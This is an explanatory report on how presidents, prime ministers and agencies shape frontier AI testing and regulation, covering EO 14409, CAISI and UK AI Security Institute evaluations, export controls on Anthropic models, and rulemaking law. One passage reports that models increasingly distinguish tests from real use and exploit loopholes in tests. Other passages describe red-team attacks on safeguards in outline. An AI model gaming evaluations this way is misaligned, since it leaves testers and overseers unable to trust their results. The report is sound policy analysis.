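# How presidents, prime ministers and their offices shape AI safety testing and regulation

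## What a head of government can do about AI testing

Presidents, prime ministers and their staffs influence how governments and companies test the most capable AI models, who may use those models first, and which rules follow, much of it without a new law. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, EO 14409), an executive order, or written instruction to federal agencies, that disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. Within a month, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a government directive, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

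### What a government test involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose" to describe models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer.

The words "at the time" matter because the models change quickly. In February 2026 those experts listed GPT-5 among their examples of language systems; by December the British government was reporting tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. This definition keeps up with the technology, but someone has to judge which models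 qualify. Under EO 14409, the director of the National Security Agency makes that judgment using a classified threshold of hacking ability, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model".

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before release. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a bank's network.

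A test starts when the developer gives government testers access to the model, either with its safeguards working or with some or all of them removed. Testing without safeguards shows roughly the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, and testing with them shows how hard they are to get around. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's AI testing centre. Later in 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Before Fable 5 launched, US and British officials, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according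 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Next the testers set tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a recent example. The institute built a mock company network, called Zero Energy, with no planted way in. It then ran three OpenAI models against the network, with their cyber safeguards disabled, to see whether they could find and use a route of attack unaided. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded.

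The last step is a report. The institute published its Zero Energy results but warned that they do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies, and outsiders will see less of that work.

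Developers can use test findings to fix weaknesses before launch, and the UK government lists this help among the institute's services. Officials learn what malicious users could do with a model and how American systems compare with foreign ones. They can also give the people who defend hospitals, banks and utilities more time to prepare.

None of these tests certifies that a model is safe. The UK government says its results show what systems can do under controlled conditions, and do not predict the future or assess current real-world risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers can miss dangerous capabilities.

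Test results also don't determine what should happen next. Congress has set no pass mark for frontier models. Anthropic says the government acted in June over a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and that the method had turned up a few known, minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic didn't think this justified recalling a commercial product. The government evidently disagreed, though its letter gave no details of its concern. Even if the two sides had agreed on a test result, someone would still have had to decide how much risk was too much, and at present that is usually someone in the executive branch.

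### Where executive influence begins and ends

Executive influence means a head of government, or staff who answer directly to them, using the leader's powers or standing to change what developers, testers or regulators do.

Executive influence differs from legislation, which a legislature has to pass and which stays in force until a later vote repeals it or a court strikes it down. It also differs from an agency's independent judgement. For example, CAISI's scientists are exercising their own judgement if they conclude from their tests that a model can break into a well-defended network, but a request from White House staff to soften or withhold that conclusion is executive influence.

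In ordinary lobbying, people who lack the office's powers ask its holder to use them. OpenAI, for example, lobbied policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent a letter in October 2026 urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Although they are legislators, their letter is closer to lobbying than to lawmaking, because it could only ask for a mandate that a bill could have created.

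It is hard to say whether a cabinet secretary's decision is also the president's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Commerce Department is outside the White House and draws its export powers from statute, so formally the decision was the department's own. But the president chooses the secretary and can dismiss him at will, so the department's biggest AI decision of the year can't reasonably be treated as independent of the president. It is harder to tell how much Trump's own staff shaped it.

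Axios calls the accumulated result a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions, with few published standards. The label fits the dealings with individual firms better than it fits EO 14409, whose full text is public.

### The instruments

Several of a president's instruments work on the government's own machinery and reach developers only indirectly.

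- **Orders.** In EO 14409 Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design, with developers, a voluntary system of early government access to powerful models. An executive order binds private firms only where a statute already gives the power to do so.
- **Appointments and dismissals.** In April 2026 the government hired a CAISI director and fired that person within days, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
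- **Control of agency publications.** CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began to ask why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The silence fits an instruction from above, but it would also fit a leaderless agency's own caution.
- **Budgets.** CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. The president proposes spending and Congress votes on it, so the two share responsibility for that figure.
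- **Review of draft rules.** Since 1993 federal agencies have had to send significant draft regulations to a White House unit, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can return a draft for more work. The unit has less to review when an administration steers AI developers outside the rulemaking process.

Other instruments act on the companies directly.

- **Requests.** In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
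- **Export controls.** These are legal limits on what foreigners may receive, and they bind. The directive of 12 June barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.
- **Procurement.** The government is a large customer and can attach conditions to its contracts. In June the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, was considering privacy and security standards for companies whose language models process government information.
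- **Convening power.** Company executives come when a president invites them. On 4 August large technology companies met at the White House, and details of the planned testing framework emerged afterwards, including an exemption for lower-cost open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported.

An administration can use several of these powers at once. A request from an office that could also restrict exports or steer government contracts carries more weight than the same request from a university laboratory, even if nobody mentions those other powers.

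### The American bodies

Six bodies recur in the American cases.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Advises the president on cybersecurity; joined in the request to OpenAI |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advises the president on science and technology; joined in the same request |
| Commerce Department | Cabinet department | Runs most export controls on commercial technology; contains NIST |
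| CAISI (now officially CAISSI) | Commerce Department, within NIST | Tests models and agrees terms of access with developers |
| National Security Agency | Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War | Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models |
| Congress | Legislature | Passes statutes, votes money and questions officials |

The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, also have duties under EO 14409.

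Responsibilities are less clearly divided in practice than in the table. Under Lutnick's direction, CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact for testing. Yet in June 2026 the request to OpenAI came from the two White House offices, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Axios also reported a quarrel between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the designated testers without knowing whether it had satisfied the government.

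Congress could settle some of this by statute. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statutory centre would be harder for a president to abolish or quietly repurpose. But a committee vote is an early stage, and a week earlier Axios had described Congress as frozen on AI with the midterm elections approaching.

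In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the prime minister normally leads a majority in the legislature, and so can turn a policy into law more easily than a US president can. A prime minister who loses that majority, however, loses office. Ministers and their departments also do much of the work. The AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than the prime minister's office.

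### Three questions to ask of any intervention

The legal form of an intervention is a poor guide to whether it is binding in practice. After OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". But Altman had told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI went along with the arrangement while saying publicly that it should not become the long-term default. Semafor called the reviews under EO 14409 "nominally voluntary", which may be right, but the best evidence would be how officials treated a company that refused.

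**Is it public?** People outside government need to know who intervened, on what grounds and by what standard. EO 14409 is public, but the testing framework that the White House finalised under it in August was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Readers of the order could learn that a review existed, but not the detailed terms on which it would run.

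Governments can quickly reverse executive action on AI, but some measures have survived a change of president without a statute behind them. The US government had lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Trump also began this term by removing rules on frontier models from Joe Biden's presidency. However, his Commerce Department kept the testing centre set up under Biden, with which leading companies had agreed to share details of their models. The department renegotiated those earlier partnerships to fit its own priorities and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

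## Executive orders compared with agency rulemaking

Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order with a signature on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. If Biden's requirements had been in a binding rule, Trump's officials would have had to follow a much longer procedure to repeal them.

A binding rule is a regulation that a federal agency issues under a power Congress has given it, and that people outside the government must obey. A company that breaks one can face fines or lose a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies work, defines "rule" more broadly. The term covers almost any agency statement about future policy, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. So an agency can issue a "rule" that binds nobody, such as guidance on how it interprets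 a statute.

### How an agency makes a binding rule

The usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The agency finds its authority. It needs a statute that gives it power over the subject, and without one a court will strike the rule down however sensible it is.
2. The agency writes a draft. If the draft is "significant", it goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Significant rules include those with large economic effects and those that raise novel legal or policy questions, so an AI rule for a dozen companies can qualify. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and can ask for changes.
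3. The agency publishes the proposal and its legal basis in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
4. Anyone may comment. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.
5. The agency considers the comments and answers the important ones. It can change its mind, but if the new version strays too far from the proposal, it has to ask the public again.
6. A significant final rule goes back to OIRA. The agency then publishes it with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.
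7. The agency sends the rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO, as the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires. Congress can use special fast procedures for 60 days to disapprove it. A disapproval needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Congress mostly uses this power against rules left by the previous president.
8. People whom the rule harms can sue. Judges ask whether the agency had the power, followed the procedure and gave reasons that fit the evidence. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have worked out the meaning of an unclear statute for themselves and no longer defer to the agency's reading.

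An agency can skip the comment stage for rules on military or foreign affairs, or when it has "good cause", such as an emergency. It can also issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments.

Lawyers call the procedure above *informal* rulemaking. Formal rulemaking resembles a trial. An official presides over a hearing, witnesses testify, the parties may cross-examine them, and the agency decides on the hearing record alone. An agency must use this procedure only when a statute requires a rule to be made "on the record" after a hearing. The Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in 1973, and formal rulemaking has been rare since.

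### What a president can order a company to do

Executive orders are instructions to federal agencies, so an order can bind a private company only through a power that Congress or the Constitution has already given the president.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that troops needed the steel and that his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief were enough. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided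 against it. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, did let the government take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them.

Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, doubtful when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it.

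Congress has said little about frontier AI, so a presidential order requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model would be legally vulnerable. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that the courts would block such a scheme at once unless it had a plausible basis in statute. Trump named no such statute in EO 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced models. He disclaimed mandatory licensing in that order, which could not have given him the power to impose it anyway.

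A president can still tell agencies to use the powers they already have, or to start writing a binding rule.

### How presidents steer rulemaking from inside

Because of OIRA's review, rulemaking is not a route that avoids the White House.

For decades this review left out independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to limit the president's control over them. On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an order (EO 14215) that extended the review to these agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. He also declared that the president's and attorney general's readings of the law bind everyone in the executive branch. The Federal Trade Commission must now submit a draft of any significant rule about AI products to the White House before publishing it.

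A recent draft shows how little outsiders can see of this stage. A Commerce Department rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on OIRA's website as pending review on 26 February 2026 and was withdrawn about two weeks later, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. The official notice gave no reason for the withdrawal, and an official would say only that the rule had always been a draft. The White House may have stopped it, another department may have objected, or Commerce may have changed its mind.

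Presidents can also discourage new rules in general. Another order from early 2025 (EO 14192) requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, which made it harder for officials to propose a new AI testing rule that year. The White House's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions and 5 significant regulatory ones in the 2025 fiscal year, a ratio of 129 to 1. That ratio somewhat overstates the programme's effect, since the 646 include minor actions such as lifting an embargo on lucky bamboo shipped in standing water. For changes to the code of regulations alone, the ratio is 43 to 1.

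### The reporting rule that never became final

Biden's AI order is the best American example of the two routes working together, because he used an order to start a rulemaking.

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order mainly targeted "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Biden told the commerce secretary to require developers of these models to report to the government.

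Biden needed a statute for this, and he chose the Defense Production Act. The act is best known for letting presidents require companies to fill government orders first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists Covid-19 vaccines, munitions and domestic minerals among its recent uses. The act also lets the president collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support national defence. So Biden, unlike Truman, could cite a statute.

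In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department reasoned that arms manufacturers already use AI in aircraft and missile launchers, and that more capable models could improve that equipment. It concluded that the government needs to know which companies are building such models, how reliable the models are, how well the companies protect them from theft, and what an enemy could do with them. The argument is coherent, but it reads like a safety policy fitted to the available statute. The department also wanted the results of tests for self-replication, which are very different from the information an ordinary survey of industrial capacity collects.

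#### What companies had already reported

Commerce didn't wait for a rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, it sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Federal Register notice calls this survey mandatory. The department's own press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a "pilot survey", which sounds a good deal gentler. (The bureau is the part of Commerce that runs export controls and industrial surveys.)

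The notice confirms that the bureau collected information this way, but it doesn't name the companies or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish those answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The public therefore has no official account of what companies reported. Few companies may have had to report. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its reporting thresholds, and said the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

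#### What the rule would have required

The proposal appeared on 11 September 2024. It would have turned the one-off survey into a permanent duty for any American company that did, or planned within six months to do, either of two things:

- train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or
- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

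Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the second threshold (10^20 operations per second) would reach the first (10^26 operations) in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so they would take longer. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden had set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, which the bureau planned to handle in a separate survey.

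Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and then had 30 days to answer the questions it sent back. The questions were to cover training plans, physical and digital security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A company with nothing more to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, equal to two or three full-time jobs.

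The proposed rule was mostly about reporting, although the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes this part of Biden's order as imposing testing and reporting requirements. The rule set no pass mark or waiting period, so a company with alarming test results could have launched its model immediately, as long as it told the bureau about them when asked.

#### What became of it

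The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024, and asked specifically about the schedule, data storage and thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the rule's use of computing power as the trigger. Trump took office just over three months after comments closed and revoked EO 14110 along with many of Biden's other orders, as a note in the U.S. Code records.

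Nobody seems to have formally withdrawn the proposed rule. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still describes it as proposed and not finalised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though its copy of the text dates from November 2024. The *Regulatory Reform Report* lists nine actions that Commerce completed in fiscal 2025, and they include neither a final version of this rule nor a withdrawal. The rule most likely lapsed when the officials who wanted it left.

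Revoking the order didn't repeal the Defense Production Act. The bureau had also cited a 2012 order that delegates the act's powers to the departments, so Trump's Commerce Department could have finished the rule. Most of those powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill to extend them by five years. In October Trump was planning to use the act to raise petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026), so presidents apparently still have at least some of its powers.

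### The exception for export controls

The requirements for public comment and court review described above largely do not apply to export controls, the strongest power that the executive branch has used on AI models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes these controls, exempts the government's export-control functions from "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of title 5 of the U.S. Code (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)). Those sections make up most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 553 covers notice and comment, sections 554 to 557 cover trial-like hearings, and sections 701 to 706 provide the ordinary route into court, including the test that lets judges throw out "arbitrary" decisions. The exemption has two narrow exceptions, both about civil penalties.

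When the Commerce Department restricts an export, it doesn't have to propose the restriction first, take comments, or defend its reasons to a judge under the usual standard. Congress exempted export controls from these requirements for an understandable reason. If the government announced a month ahead that it would stop sales of a weapon component, buyers would spend the month stocking up. But the same exemption applies when the "export" is a foreigner using a commercial AI model, as in the June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

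The AI Diffusion Rule shows that an administration can stop enforcing a general regulation without repealing it. Commerce published it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It had officially taken effect two days before publication, but most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The text stayed in the code of regulations. A year later the department had still not formally repealed it, and its 2026 regulatory programme scheduled the repeal for the end of that fiscal year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The draft that disappeared from OIRA's website in March was meant to replace the rule.

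This case weakens the usual claim that regulations are durable and executive orders are not. The administration used a press release to stop enforcing a published regulation, about as quickly as it revoked EO 14110. The export-control exemption helped, but any agency's decision to stop enforcing a rule can be hard to challenge.

Congress kept one check, the Congressional Review Act, because the exemption stops at section 706 of title 5 and the Act begins at section 801. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress. Commerce replied that the release only announced the start of a process. In May 2026, GAO found that the planned repeal was a first step, but that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every company under it and changed their obligations. GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce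 should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO can't make Commerce enforce the rule, though, and its finding mainly helps members of Congress who want a vote.

The Congressional Review Act doesn't cover rules "of particular applicability", which GAO describes in the same decision as those addressed to an identified entity and based on its specific circumstances. A letter restricting one named AI company would probably fit that description. If so, the department could act against that company without notice and comment, ordinary court review or reporting to Congress, at least some of which would apply to a general rule.

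The company could still sue on constitutional grounds, or argue that officials had gone beyond what the export statute allows. In a partial precedent from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a requirement to get an arms-export licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that his source code was speech under the First Amendment, but the litigation ended without a binding ruling (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*), so nobody knows how far the argument would protect an AI developer.

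### Whether approval rules for AI could survive in court

Mark and Scher examine approval regulation, under which a developer must show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. This is a stronger policy than any Biden or Trump has adopted. Their examples are the agencies that certify aircraft, approve medicines and license nuclear reactors. They think such a system could survive in court, but only if Congress creates it.

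Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political importance. Whether companies may release frontier models surely qualifies. An agency that tried to build a licensing system out of an old statute, such as the Defense Production Act, would probably lose in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting rule had a stronger legal basis, since the act explicitly mentions collecting information.

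On free speech, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are closer to a working machine than to an explanation addressed to other people. Even if courts treated a model as speech, Mark and Scher think an approval system could stand as an "administrative prior restraint", a permit requirement with enough procedural protection for the applicant. They are less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They see little danger from due-process claims if the statute makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when.

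One paper warns that the largest obstacle to a system of approval rules would be rulemaking procedure, because agencies write rules more slowly than AI develops. The warning is more telling because the paper is sympathetic to such rules. Even if a statute solved the legal problem, the agency could still be writing rules for outdated models.

### The case for rulemaking

The argument for using notice and comment has three premises, and none of them is as secure as it looks in a textbook.

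The first argument for rulemaking is that officials make better rules when affected people can comment. This is plausible for AI because much of the expertise is outside government, and the bureau openly asked for help with its thresholds. Under EO 14409, agencies design the review system with AI developers, and Just Security points out that the order mentions no other group. The objection is that useful comments cost money. The bureau described every company likely to be above its thresholds as "well-resourced", and those companies can hire lawyers and engineers to write long comments. A hospital at risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks probably won't. Still, the bureau required anyone who filed a confidential comment to file a public version too, so the hospital could at least have read what the developers were asking for.

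Supporters also say that having to give reasons disciplines an agency. It does force officials to find and publish a legal basis that critics can attack. But officials can choose the policy first and the reasons later, and the defence-industry argument for the reporting rule seems partly like a reason chosen that way. The more candid discussion may happen during White House review, mostly out of public view.

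Court review gives companies a remedy when an agency exceeds its powers or ignores the evidence, and the prospect of review makes agencies careful. A developer harmed by a strict rule can easily show a court its losses, but someone who thinks the rule is too weak and fears a disaster in five years will struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require. Review may therefore push agencies towards rules that developers won't contest.

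### The case for executive orders

Of the supposed differences between executive orders and agency rulemaking, speed has the best evidence. Biden's order produced a mandatory survey in under three months, while the corresponding rule was still unfinished when he left office almost a year later. But the order was quick because the Defense Production Act already let the government demand answers. Without such a statute, a president can act quickly only by asking for voluntary cooperation. Rulemaking can also be faster than the standard procedure, because agencies with good cause can issue binding rules before taking comments.

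Defenders of executive orders can also argue that some of this work has to be secret. If the government published exactly which hacking tasks put a model above the threshold in EO 14409, developers could train their models to fail those tasks, and attackers would learn what officials worry about. That seems right for the tests, but it's a poor reason to be vague about everything else. The bureau's proposal had a public threshold, public deadlines and confidential answers. Trump's order, as Just Security notes, doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model or limit how long that access can stay exclusive. It's hard to see how publishing those terms would help an attacker.

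The remaining argument for executive orders is that a president can amend them quickly, whereas any number that officials write into an AI rule may be out of date within a couple of years. But agencies can also plan for change when they write a rule, and the bureau intended to update its technical thresholds as models changed. The next president can also scrap an order just as quickly, which makes it hard for companies to plan or for testers to build up staff.

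An article in Just Security objects that flexible power lets an administration reward its friends. It argues that large developers may welcome a system run on personal discretion because they have the access to shape it, which smaller competitors lack. The article came out soon after Trump signed the order, so it based this prediction on the text and on the administration's conduct in other fields, such as university funding. There was one early sign in support of the prediction, which was that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners, although nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

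## Innovation and safety as aims of the same office

Trump wants to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to stop powerful models from doing serious damage. Since the spring of 2026, his advisers have been arguing over how much of one aim he has to give up for the other. The argument is hard to settle partly because the White House uses "innovation" and "safety" loosely.

White House documents treat innovation as both an outcome, American "dominance" of AI, and a method, regulating companies as little as possible. Government testing doesn't have to threaten American dominance, and it might even help by giving defenders time to prepare. But it conflicts with minimal regulation almost by definition, because even a voluntary review gives officials a part in product releases that they didn't have before.

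Safety has mostly meant national security and, since April 2026, mostly hacking. The Washington Times (2026) noted that EO 14409 deals with cybersecurity and national defence, with little on AI safety or oversight as such.

### Policy before Mythos

In his first week back in office, Trump signed EO 14179 (23 January 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Dominance was supposed to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, so security was an aim from the start, but one expected to follow from being ahead. Trump also told officials to review the policies made under Biden's AI order and suspend or revise any that conflicted with the new one, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To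 American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House published it in July 2025. Three of them signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's AI and cryptocurrency "czar"; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The introduction (reposted on Ernest Chiang's website) calls the plan "our roadmap to victory" in a race with other countries. The plan also covered testing. In briefing notes for a hearing on the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) listed "advancing AI evaluations" among the aims the plan shared with an earlier report by a bipartisan House task force.

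The White House gave up little by supporting evaluations while nobody there was proposing to delay a model's release. Trump's next major executive order concerned state AI rules.

### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he argued that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" and that 50 sets of state rules would be hardest on start-ups. He wanted federal law to displace state law, which is called preemption. But a president can't do this by order. It takes the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, so Trump told his agencies to pressure the states in three other ways.

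One was litigation. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It was to argue, among other things, that the laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states or that existing federal regulations preempt them. Neither argument looks easy to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar commerce argument from pork producers, who had challenged California's ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs, even those raised in other states. And there are hardly any federal regulations on frontier models that could preempt a state law.

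Trump also used federal funding to put pressure on states. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband funding that doesn't go towards building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

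Finally, Trump gave tasks to two regulators. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission mainly regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so it would first have to find authority over AI in its statutes. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, though courts wouldn't have to follow its view.

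Trump named one law in the order, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results. Two other state laws matter more for frontier models. California's, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Trump seems to have had such laws in mind when he told the commerce secretary to look for disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment.

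The order didn't repeal any of these laws, and New York added another later the same month. Trump exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres, but only from the bill he told his advisers to draft. The exemption doesn't cover lawsuits or funding conditions, so the Justice Department could still sue a state over a child-safety law.

That bill took the form of recommendations to Congress, which the White House released on 20 March as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The four-page framework makes 27 recommendations and relies on existing agencies for oversight, according to DH Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving states their powers over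 fraud, child protection, consumer protection and zoning. The White House would have had less need to ask if the agencies had been able to remove these laws on their own.

The White House wanted Congress to make sure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plans to "mitigate potential concerns". The clause mentions consulting developers but not testing a model before release.

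By May, the White House seemed less hostile to state regulation than the December order implies. It had given OpenAI approval to seek state AI regulations, according to people with knowledge of the matter quoted in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. If they were right, the White House was more willing to accept a state rule when a leading developer wanted it.

### The turn after Mythos

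In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It shared the model with the US government and a small group of technology companies and banks so they could fix their own systems first. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House, despite its commitment to minimal regulation, then stopped Anthropic from widening the group, on national security grounds.

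Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

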